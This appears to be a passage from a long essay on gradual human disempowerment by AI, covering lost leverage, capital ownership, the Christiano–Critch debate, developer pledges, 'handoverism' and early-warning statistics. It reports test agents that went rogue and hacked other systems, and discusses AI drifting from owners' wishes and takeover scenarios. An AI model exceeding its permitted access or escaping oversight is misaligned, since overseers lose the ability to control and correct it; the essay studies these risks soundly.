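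The governments do not seem to have written down either version. Voice of America reported in November that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised the leaders' differences. Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The written results of their September summit, two months earlier, include regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nothing about who decides to use force (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

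An unwritten understanding can still matter. In 2024 Xi and President Biden both affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that this was not a formal agreement. Each government thought the policy was sensible whatever the other did, and they chose the same occasion to announce it, so the promise lasts as long as each government has its own reasons to keep it.

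Even a strict treaty that used Bessent's wording would do little to preserve people's leverage. If one officer approves an attack by a thousand armed drones, a human is involved, but there are no longer a thousand soldiers who might refuse. The understanding also covers only military operations, and governments usually send the police to deal with their own citizens.

### Protest

Protest draws much of its force from the other kinds of leverage. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They found that 53% of the largely non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones, and they attribute much of the difference to size. A large and varied crowd can stop more of the economy. It is also more likely to include relatives of soldiers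 and officials, which leads some of those soldiers and officials to change sides.

If AI did the work and staffed the security forces, protesters could disrupt very little and would have no soldiers or police to win over. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with good enough AI might predict unrest and prevent it before it put pressure on the government. Protest was already becoming less effective. Chenoweth found that only about a third of non-violent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and suspected that governments had learned to counter them and that movements relied too much on street demonstrations.

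AI poses a more immediate problem for quieter forms of protest, such as writing to a ministry. A letter carries some weight because somebody took the time to write it. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that one person can now produce thousands of plausible comments, appeals or complaints for almost nothing. Officials then have to ignore some of them, make it harder to submit them, or let an AI system choose which ones they read. Even without AI, activists overloaded local election offices with records requests after the 2020 US election. Marches are harder to fake because people still have to turn up.

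### People who keep their rights without being needed

Barnett points out that the law protects retired people even though they no longer work. The same point applies to shareholders, who collect dividends without working for them, and to minorities that courts protect despite being too small to gain much leverage by striking. If law and votes protect these groups now, they could presumably protect everyone after AI takes over the work. This is the main objection to the idea that people's influence depends on their usefulness.

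In Australia, for example, the government used an automated scheme from 2015, later known as Robodebt, to compare benefit payments with tax records, and it demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people based on a faulty calculation. The software replaced officials who would have checked each case. People living on benefits had almost no economic leverage, but one of them, Deanna Amato, took the government to court, and in 2019 it conceded that it had no legal basis for the debt it had claimed. It later refunded or cancelled more than A$1 billion of debts.

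Powerful people may also hesitate to weaken laws that protect them. The owner of an AI company relies on much the same property law as a retired teacher with savings. This shared reliance is only a partial defence, because governments have often taken property from one group while leaving everyone else's alone.

The reply is that these protections depend on people whose work is needed. Judges hear the cases, clerks make the payments, and police officers carry out court orders. Workers vote for pensions partly because they expect to draw one. Even the very rich depend on them. *Property and Political Power* (Claassen, 2021) draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Winters's argument that the very rich in democracies no longer defend their own property, as warlords and feudal lords did, but leave that to the state bureaucracy.

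Nazi Germany's murder of disabled people is disturbing historical evidence for the reply. From 1940 the government killed about 70,000 patients in gas chambers, and its propaganda described such people as a burden on those who worked. The courts did not protect them. In August 1941, after relatives complained and the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings from the pulpit, Hitler halted the gassings. Historians disagree about how much the protests influenced him, and doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation and injection. But the regime was fighting a war and needed the public's support, which gave the protesters leverage the patients lacked.

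The objection shows that a particular group can keep its rights without leverage of its own. But it is much weaker evidence that a whole society could, because every example comes from a country where people staff the courts, the police and the army. AI enforcers might protect rights just as well, or better, if they followed the law. People's rights would then depend on who could change the law or the enforcers' instructions, and whether those people had any reason to listen to the public.

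### Whether owning capital would be enough

People who are no longer needed might try to keep their power by owning capital, living as shareholders in an economy that AI runs. Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that this would not preserve their power, citing the landowning aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system but still lost its dominance.

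England shows how this could happen without a revolution. In the 1870s about 7,000 landowners held roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Cheap American grain then cut their rents, the government raised taxes on inherited estates in 1894, and in 1911 Parliament ended the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. Meanwhile, much larger fortunes were coming from factories, railways and banks.

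Millidge gives several reasons to expect the same with AI. The most valuable capital may take a new form, as it did when factories overtook farmland. Investors can't buy a share of everything, because index funds hold established companies and much of the growth comes from new ones. Landlords could charge farmers nearly all they could afford because everyone knew what a field would yield, but nobody will know in advance what a new AI business is worth. AI systems that trade on their own account could therefore keep some of the profit and reinvest it.

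That share would then compound. In Millidge's illustration, if the original owners lose 1% of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically. The speed of the decline depends heavily on the size of the loss. At 1% a round, the owners would still have about 90% after ten rounds and about half after 69. If the economy doubled each round, it would be about 6 × 10²⁰ times its original size by round 69. At 50% a round, the owners would have about 3% after five rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners in today's economy probably keep less than half of the new value, so the faster decline better represents the argument.

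Owners may also lose control before they lose their wealth. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and AI managers would work faster and understand more. Millidge therefore writes that "the practical point of no return may have been passed long before" people's share of ownership had fallen very far. Millidge still expects that most people could live very well for decades, and that their political power would outlast their economic power.

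Several readers thought the aristocracy was a counterexample, since many of its heirs are still rich. Others answered that this leaves out the families who lost everything to revolution or land reform.

Another reader gave the best answer to Millidge, asking what would happen if AI systems reliably obeyed their owners and performed as well as any that didn't. The aristocrats had to hire managers and workers with interests of their own. If they had owned 80% of the capital, and 80% of the industrialists and workers had cared only about enriching them, they would probably have kept most of their wealth. Obedient AI managers would remove the conflict of interest between owners and managers, so very little value would go to anyone else.

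This argument is convincing, but the reader assumed a peaceful world, and owners would still need somebody to enforce their property rights. Capital also protects only the people who own it. In the United States, the richest 10% of households hold nearly 90% of household-owned shares, and the poorer half hold about 1%. Most people would have to acquire capital first, and they would probably need their votes or some other leverage to get it.

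## What could still return control to people after a large transfer to AI

If AI systems reliably obey their owners, the owners could take back any work they had handed over by asking for it. This is the simplest route back, and it would work even after most people had lost their leverage, as long as someone with the authority to give the order wanted to give it.

### Asking for the work back

In 2021, Paul Christiano objected to Critch's story of the production web, in which automated companies trade among themselves until people run out of food and water. He argued that if each company's AI did what the shareholders wanted, the company would still automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as any other, but the shareholders would own what it produced and could spend it as they liked. If drinking water were running out, an AI chief executive working for them would try as hard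 to find water as to find electricity for the factories. Christiano asked why it wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

Critch answered that the board would have told the AI executive to stop having such meetings. At first the directors meet it regularly and correct its course. Then they notice that the meetings slow the company down, and tell it to decide more by itself. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because their competitors have done the same. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but nobody manages to arrange it.

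Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays at 1. This comparison is too pessimistic for a company that can correct its mistakes. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of being what the owners want, only about 100 in a million will be bad. But the same arithmetic shows why the meetings matter. If they happen every 1,000 decisions, the chance of reaching the next one without a bad decision is about 90%. If they happen every 10,000, it is about 37%.

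Critch also expects companies that pursue only growth to outcompete those that also pursue something else, such as a good life for people. Christiano replied that pursuing something else costs very little. A company can reinvest as much as its rivals for years and later ask its owners what to do with the money. Even a regular payout can be affordable if it is small. Suppose two companies start at the same size and earn the same return, but one gives its owners a share of its capital every year. After 50 years, it will be about 60% as large as the other if the share is 1%, and about 0.5% as large if the share is 10%. Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thought that ignoring their interests could be a big advantage early on, when companies were racing each other.

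They also disagreed about what to call the AI executive. Christiano considered it plainly misaligned, because an AI system that returns people's property only if they check on it every day is not doing what they want. Another participant thought the answer might depend on how much work it took to check and correct the system. It had hardly drifted if a small team could put it right in a couple of days, but Christiano's description was fairer if correcting it took much of the effort that had gone into training it.

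Christiano has the better argument about the owners. An AI system that hands work back on request keeps R high for whoever can make the request, though a board that no longer meets may not realise that it should ask. His argument is much weaker for everyone else. For example, a bank's obedient AI would return the work to the bank, which might not want to rehire its clerks.

People would also need to be able to do the work. If a minister asked an obedient AI system to hand back the tax office, it would do so the same day, but the minister would still have to find human inspectors. The system could keep collecting taxes while they trained, which would avoid much of the disruption that removing AI would otherwise cause.

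### What developers have promised

Whether AI systems would hand work back depends partly on how companies train them. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 2026), Mills quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

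Training an AI toward an aim doesn't guarantee the result. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and hacked other systems. That was an accident in testing and people regained control, but it shows that a company can lose track of agents it built and was watching.

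People could depend on a model too much to switch it off, even if it always accepted shutdown. This is the soft point of no return. Neither promise addresses it, because both cover only how the model behaves towards the people in charge of it and don't limit how dependent customers become.

OpenAI doubts that obedience would be enough. Its statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, that even a perfectly aligned system vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". People can hardly ask for control back if they can't tell what they have given away or whether they got it all back.

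The statement proposes that developers prove their safeguards before passing each threshold of capability, and that the limits loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Downes (2026), a short commentary that shares the statement's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company might sometimes fail to prove its safeguards. But a limit that can always rise offers little protection unless someone other than the company decides when to raise it.

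### Time to act together

One reader of Critch's story thought that its slow versions required people to be surprisingly foolish. In them, automated companies spread for years while governments have good reasons to shut them down and still can, yet nobody does. The reader knew of no exact precedent, although the response to covid-19, the approach to the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis came close. A sudden takeover requires a much smaller failure, because people only have to miss one decisive moment, so on this view people are safer if the process is slow.

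The researcher Carl Shulman added that only a few governments would have to agree. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, together about two-fifths of the world economy. Their share of AI and computing was even larger. Such governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than the threat of extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would hear of that threat in time, and they could give up some growth and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman acknowledged that this might change if AI let small firms or countries catch up before the great powers could stop them.

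Critch replied that nobody has to be foolish for this to happen. Each company or government may see the danger clearly and still lose out if it stops alone, and competition law can prevent companies from agreeing to stop together. Critch put the chance that rival cultures would race each other to extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single system. Shulman agreed that America and China might knowingly take enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't.

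Governments have a mixed record of acting on known dangers. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they almost entirely succeeded. In 1992 they agreed to prevent dangerous climate change, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. A long failure to act on a known danger is therefore less unusual than the reader of Critch's story supposed. Few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals, and substitutes were soon available. Dependence on AI work looks more like dependence on fossil fuels, because it would extend across the whole economy and the alternative would cost more.

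Shulman's argument also assumes that the warning would frighten the people who received it. Leaders who learn that they and everyone else will die have a strong reason to cooperate. If they learn that voters will have much less influence in thirty years, they may not mind, and some might be pleased. The argument is therefore more convincing about the last stage of the process, when extinction is the danger, than about the earlier stages, when control would be easier to recover.

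By the end of 2026 the leading developers were at least calling for coordination. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that OpenAI's statement came hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

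These delays are short, and Anthropic imposed them only on itself. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a more demanding plan by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI. Barak expects this to fail at the current speed and does not know a good way to set or enforce a lower one.

People also keep losing skills while they negotiate. If a treaty took as long as some arms control agreements have, there might be nobody left who knew how to do the work it returned to people.

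### Resistance before the shift is complete

The public might not wait for governments to agree. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as smoothly as described, focusing on those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička's main objection is that these scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as public alarm that leads to regulation. As a result, society in these scenarios moves towards disaster almost unopposed. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

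The paper then describes how people might change the course of events by acting on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Those beliefs can lead to organised conflict. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing a movement of people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines replaced.

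AI in the home could also divide people, with some growing attached to AI companions and others resenting systems that watched them and told them what to do. Europe, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI would spread through them at different speeds. Jedlička concludes that the future will probably branch, with reversals and sudden turns, and criticises Kulveit and colleagues for expecting one "global and permanent" outcome.

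Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting superhuman AI, which may happen before anyone builds such a system. He reserves the term for responses strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't count. If such a break happened, the expectation of superhuman AI might help prevent people from building it.

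Jedlička does not claim that resistance would win. Some paths could still end in disempowerment, and a government that crushed a revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. Events could also follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. The paper uses history to illustrate recurring patterns and does not estimate their probabilities.

Jedlička goes slightly too far in charging that all the feedback Kulveit and colleagues describe makes things worse. They also describe people pushing back, though they give reasons to expect this resistance to fail. Jedlička notes one of these, the assumption that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt, but doesn't show that it is wrong. This is the main gap in the critique, because people lose the leverage they need to resist as the shift proceeds. Resistance is therefore more likely to stop the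 shift early than to reverse it late.

The machine-breakers whom Jedlička cites had mixed results. English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the new machines continued to spread. Farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 had more success. The courts transported hundreds of them to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines did not return on the old scale. Threshing machines saved farmers little because labour was cheap, so AI that saved its users a great deal would be harder to keep out.

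Some of the American public is already hostile to AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77% worried that such centres would raise electricity costs (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). These worries are mostly about local costs, and cheaper power might settle them without returning any work from AI to people. But movements often begin with complaints like these, and voters can still block the construction of data centres.

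Differences between countries could help people regain control later. If one country kept its human doctors and tax inspectors while its neighbours replaced theirs with AI, the neighbours could recruit teachers from that country, provided it had withstood competition from those that automated.

### Using AI to recover

AI might also make people better at governing it. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit recalls that in 2023 Barnett thought people could disrupt the drift towards AI control by using AI for forecasting and coordination. Kulveit criticises Barnett for forgetting this in later work that presented the outcome as inevitable. One participant in the discussion of Critch's story suggested going further by asking obedient AI systems to design successors that are good at cooperating. Each system would have reason to become more cooperative if it thought there was even a small chance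 that the others would do the same. This would address the failure to bargain that Critch's argument depends on.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests at the speed of AI-run institutions. A parent with no time to read a 900-page planning bill could have a delegate read it, find the clause about the local school and object. In *AI*, an investor's newsletter, Parekh (2026) similarly prefers billions of AI systems working for eight billion people to one or two that run everything.

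AI delegates would help people make their case, but institutions would still have to listen. A ministry that no longer needs its citizens can ignore a well-argued objection as easily as a poor one. The richest people and companies could also afford the best delegates. An owner who relied on a delegate for years might lose the ability to judge its work, and would then have to recover that ability too. Delegates would probably help most while elections and courts still worked, by keeping people better informed and helping them organise faster.

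The case for AI as a teacher is stronger. In the earlier invented example, a profession needed 14 years to rebuild half its capacity after 20 years of full delegation. If AI tutors doubled how fast the profession could grow, rebuilding that half would take about eight years, because a shortage of teachers causes most of the delay.

An AI system that had done a job for decades might have complete records of its method, unlike the makers of Fogbank. But people might not be able to follow that method, and some skills need practice on real patients or machines, which a tutor cannot speed up much.

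### Handing over control on purpose

All these routes depend on somebody wanting control back. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo describes people who don't expect to want it, or who think it is pointless to try. An employee of a big AI laboratory told her that superintelligence could no longer be stopped, and that the only future he could see was the permanent disempowerment of humanity under a hopefully benevolent AI. He did not prefer this outcome, but he was more afraid that everyone would die.

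Teslo uses the term "handoverism" for the view that people should entrust their future to AI. In one version, the blogger Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were convinced it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that it was, and asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

The essay relies on conversations in one city, so it can't show how common the view is. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but that estimate is based on an impression rather than a survey.

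Resignation seems to matter at least as much as enthusiasm. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, uses the title phrase for the industry's belief that AI will displace human control. In the Harvard lecture the essay comes from, Ball said people share this belief because they think the outcome "is inevitable", not because they think it is good. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, rejects Ball's account.

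The belief that nothing can stop the process could help make it true, just as the fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail. Engineers who believe this will keep building, and officials who believe them will not prepare for any other outcome. Teslo has also said that some people in San Francisco would like an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. These people, at least, might welcome a binding agreement.

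The argument became public on 25 November, when Mills reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to driverless cars, saying it is irrational to insist on human drivers once statistics show that machines are safer. Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

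Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that he compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient, and that he said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, explains that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

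Readers disagreed about whether this reply settled the matter. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams thinks it is fair to infer support for a handover from what Amodei and other Anthropic leaders have written. Mowshowitz finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but thinks no laboratory has a stable alternative to a handover except not building superintelligence.

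Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear enough today, but governing consists largely of tasks. A ministry drafts rules, assesses applications, inspects businesses and advises the minister. People could hand each of these tasks to AI for as good a reason as they hand over driving, without ever voting for AI to govern. Once AI did them all, the minister might still sign every decision but be unable to make a different one. To maintain the distinction, people would need a list of tasks to keep even when AI does them better, and the dispute produced none.

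### A choice that people cannot take back

Suppose a country voted, freely and by a large majority, to let an AI system run its government, and the voters could not later undo this. Under the working definition, the country would have passed its point of no return. R is the same whether people lost control by accident or gave it up gladly. Their consent matters to the separate question of whether the transfer was wrong.

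By contrast, a country that could take control back but preferred not to would still have a high R, because the option is open to it. The two countries might look identical for decades, with contented citizens and an AI government, until the citizens of one decided they wanted control back.

Some irrevocable choices are reasonable, such as having a child. But John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. A permanent handover to AI is harder to justify than such a sale, since it would also bind people who had no vote. A 20-year-old in 2090 whose grandparents chose the handover would have the same small chance of restoring human control as one whose grandparents lost it through carelessness.

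Choosing an AI with better judgement than its makers might not help return control to people. Forethought, a research organisation, published an argument that any handoff should go to AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics, so that they don't preserve the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century for ever. Such a handoff could correct some of humanity's mistakes, but it would not let people correct any mistakes the AI makes.

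A right to leave can make a long transfer reversible. Britain gave up its independent trade policy when it joined the European Community in 1973. The EU's treaties later included a procedure for leaving, which Britain used after its 2016 referendum. By then it had hardly any experienced trade negotiators, so it hired the New Zealander Crawford Falconer as chief trade negotiation adviser. Leaving took more than three years and was expensive, but the procedure worked, partly because Britain still had its own parliament, courts and civil service, and other countries still had negotiators it could hire.

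An expiry date can also fail to return power. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it for four years. The police had already arrested many of the Communist members, and stormtroopers stood in the building. When the four years were up, Hitler's party was the only one left in parliament, and it renewed the law. A ten-year handover to AI would end on time only if people could still run what they were taking back, and whoever controlled the AI let them take it.

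## Whether the point of no return could be recognised in time

A warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. They have to notice the problem, decide what to do and rebuild whatever skills and staff they have lost. If the point of no return is 15 years away and these steps take 2, 3 and 8 years, people have 2 years to spare. If rebuilding takes 11 years instead, the steps take 16 years in total and it is already too late.

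This assumes that the new staff must be ready before the point of no return. The working definition is less strict, because a group that has begun its recovery has a set period to finish it. If rebuilding can continue after the point of no return, the group only has to notice the problem and decide to rebuild before then.

Nobody will know the date in advance, so waiting for better evidence is risky. If, for example, the point were equally likely to come at any time between 10 and 20 years from now, a response that takes 13 years would have a 70% chance of being finished in time, and one that takes 16 would have a 40% chance. Each year of waiting would lower either chance by 10 percentage points.

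People can also try to push the point back, but some measures gain very little time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model "very substantial" for an industry in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimate from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

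Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. Lifland expects this to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

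These estimates measure how fast AI improves, but gradual disempowerment also depends on how fast people adopt it. Anthropic also wanted the six weeks for work on security and alignment. A delay of 2 to 3 days is about 0.05% of the 13 years in the first example, and 126 days is less than 3%. Keeping enough experts in their jobs to cut rebuilding from 8 years to 6 would gain far more time.

### Wages that rise until they collapse

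*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how wages could keep rising until shortly before they collapse, so rising wages may be poor evidence that the economy will continue to need people. The paper's model divides all work into small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Production needs all the tasks together, so a shortage in one holds back the rest.

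At first people are scarce, so output and wages rise when machines take over a task and free people for tasks that machines can't do. But as fewer human-only tasks remain, more people crowd into each of them, while the machines are spread over more tasks. Eventually each human task has as much labour as each automated task has capital. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine, and earns the same.

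This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. That share is 50% when the two amounts are equal and about 91% when there is ten times as much capital as labour. The table shows the second case, using Korinek and Suh's equations and their assumption that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Output and wages both start at 1.

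| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Someone watching only wages would see them rise more than sixfold by the time machines do 80% of the tasks, with little sign of trouble. As that share grows from 82% to 91%, wages fall by about 85% while output grows by another third. High wages reflect how badly employers need people at that stage, but they are a poor guide to what happens next.

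The table holds the amount of capital fixed, but people save and invest, and more capital makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated this under several assumptions about the speed of automation. When machines take 20 years to learn every task, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. When machines take five years, wages collapse after about three, so a government that needed five years to notice and decide would act too late. The 20-year and five-year timescales are assumptions based on remarks by Geoffrey Hinton, so the model can't predict whether or when wages will collapse.

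Falling wages could also cause a false alarm, because nobody could tell from wages alone whether a collapse was temporary while it was happening. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks that machines can't do. Wages collapse, then start growing again around year 9, once investment has caught up. Korinek stresses in a later summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), that wages can fall even if full automation never arrives.

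### Growth as a warning sign

People's incomes can rise while their share of total output shrinks. If output grows by 8% a year and the human share of it falls by 5% a year, human income still grows by 2.6% a year (1.08 × 0.95 = 1.026). After 30 years, the human share would have fallen from, say, 60% to 13%, but most voters would probably be satisfied because they would earn more than twice as much as before.

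Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the point of no return will probably come before GDP growth accelerates. A sudden acceleration might be a clearer sign that AI was taking over the economy, but it would then come too late to serve as a warning. Better AI would cause both, but they may require different abilities, and one may come much sooner than the other. To speed up the world economy, AI has to become cheap enough to do millions of people's jobs, and companies have to design products and build factories. Gaining political influence might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival powers might also keep their best AI to themselves, so that it contributed little to GDP.

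Kokotajlo gives the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies could no longer do much to prevent European supremacy. But world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850.

A reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* commented that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year, which doubles it in 500 years. If the world had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, its population would have increased about 4,000 times, but the usual estimates are closer to 50 times. Kokotajlo, who wrote the post, accepted that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth, and that the history supported his argument less than he had thought.

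Paul Christiano was not convinced by *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reported in a later review of it. Christiano expects companies to develop AI products much faster than earlier inventions, so these products could raise growth in the months or years before far better systems arrive. Matthew Barnett gave the argument against GDP some support, noting that firms have to reorganise to use a technology such as the steam engine or the computer, and that the cost of reorganising can reduce output at first.

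Christiano's argument seems stronger for gradual disempowerment than for a sudden takeover. Firms would hand most of the work to AI in order to produce more or spend less, and much of the gain would appear in GDP. But statisticians often value public services at what they cost, so a ministry that replaced its staff with cheaper AI could lower measured GDP. A country might therefore automate its police and tax office without any visible boom.

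### The Collingridge dilemma

Wages and growth are examples of a wider problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the early 1900s a British Royal Commission thought its worst effect was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time traffic deaths and pollution became serious, people had built suburbs that were hard to live in without a car.

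Delegation to AI tends to be easiest to reverse when there is least evidence that it matters. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank could cancel its cuts to 45 customer service jobs within weeks, but nobody could have shown that those jobs mattered to human influence over the economy. As more institutions hand over work to AI, the evidence will improve, but reversal will become harder.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct and quick to show up, and keeping alternatives available, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not expect to solve the problem. A government could follow this advice without knowing where the point of no return was, and that uncertainty would be its reason for keeping some human tax inspectors. But it would have to pay them every year, even when nothing went wrong.

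Societies sometimes recognise a danger long before they act on it. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 or ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. Gradual disempowerment may follow the same pattern. Researchers partly recognised the danger by describing it before most of it had happened, but a prediction that other experts dispute is unlikely to persuade a government to spend money.

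### Early-warning statistics

Ecologists have tried to detect approaching tipping points without knowing in advance where they are. A clear lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years and then suddenly turn murky. While the lake is healthy, it recovers quickly from disturbances such as storms. Near the tipping point, the forces that restore it weaken and recovery takes longer. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes this effect, usually called critical slowing down, as the basis of most early-warning statistics.

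The simplest model of it is a first-order autoregressive process. Let x(t) be how far the lake is from its normal state at time t:

x(t + 1) = φ × x(t) + e(t)

Here e(t) is a new random disturbance with variance s², and φ (phi) is the fraction of the old disturbance that remains after one step. For φ between 0 and 1, the correlation between one measurement and the next, called the autocorrelation, is φ itself. The variance of x is

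s² / (1 − φ²)

Slower recovery means a higher φ, so both statistics rise. In the table, s² is 1.

| φ | Steps for a disturbance to shrink by half | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

The disturbances are the same size in every row. The variance grows because each one lingers and the next adds to it.

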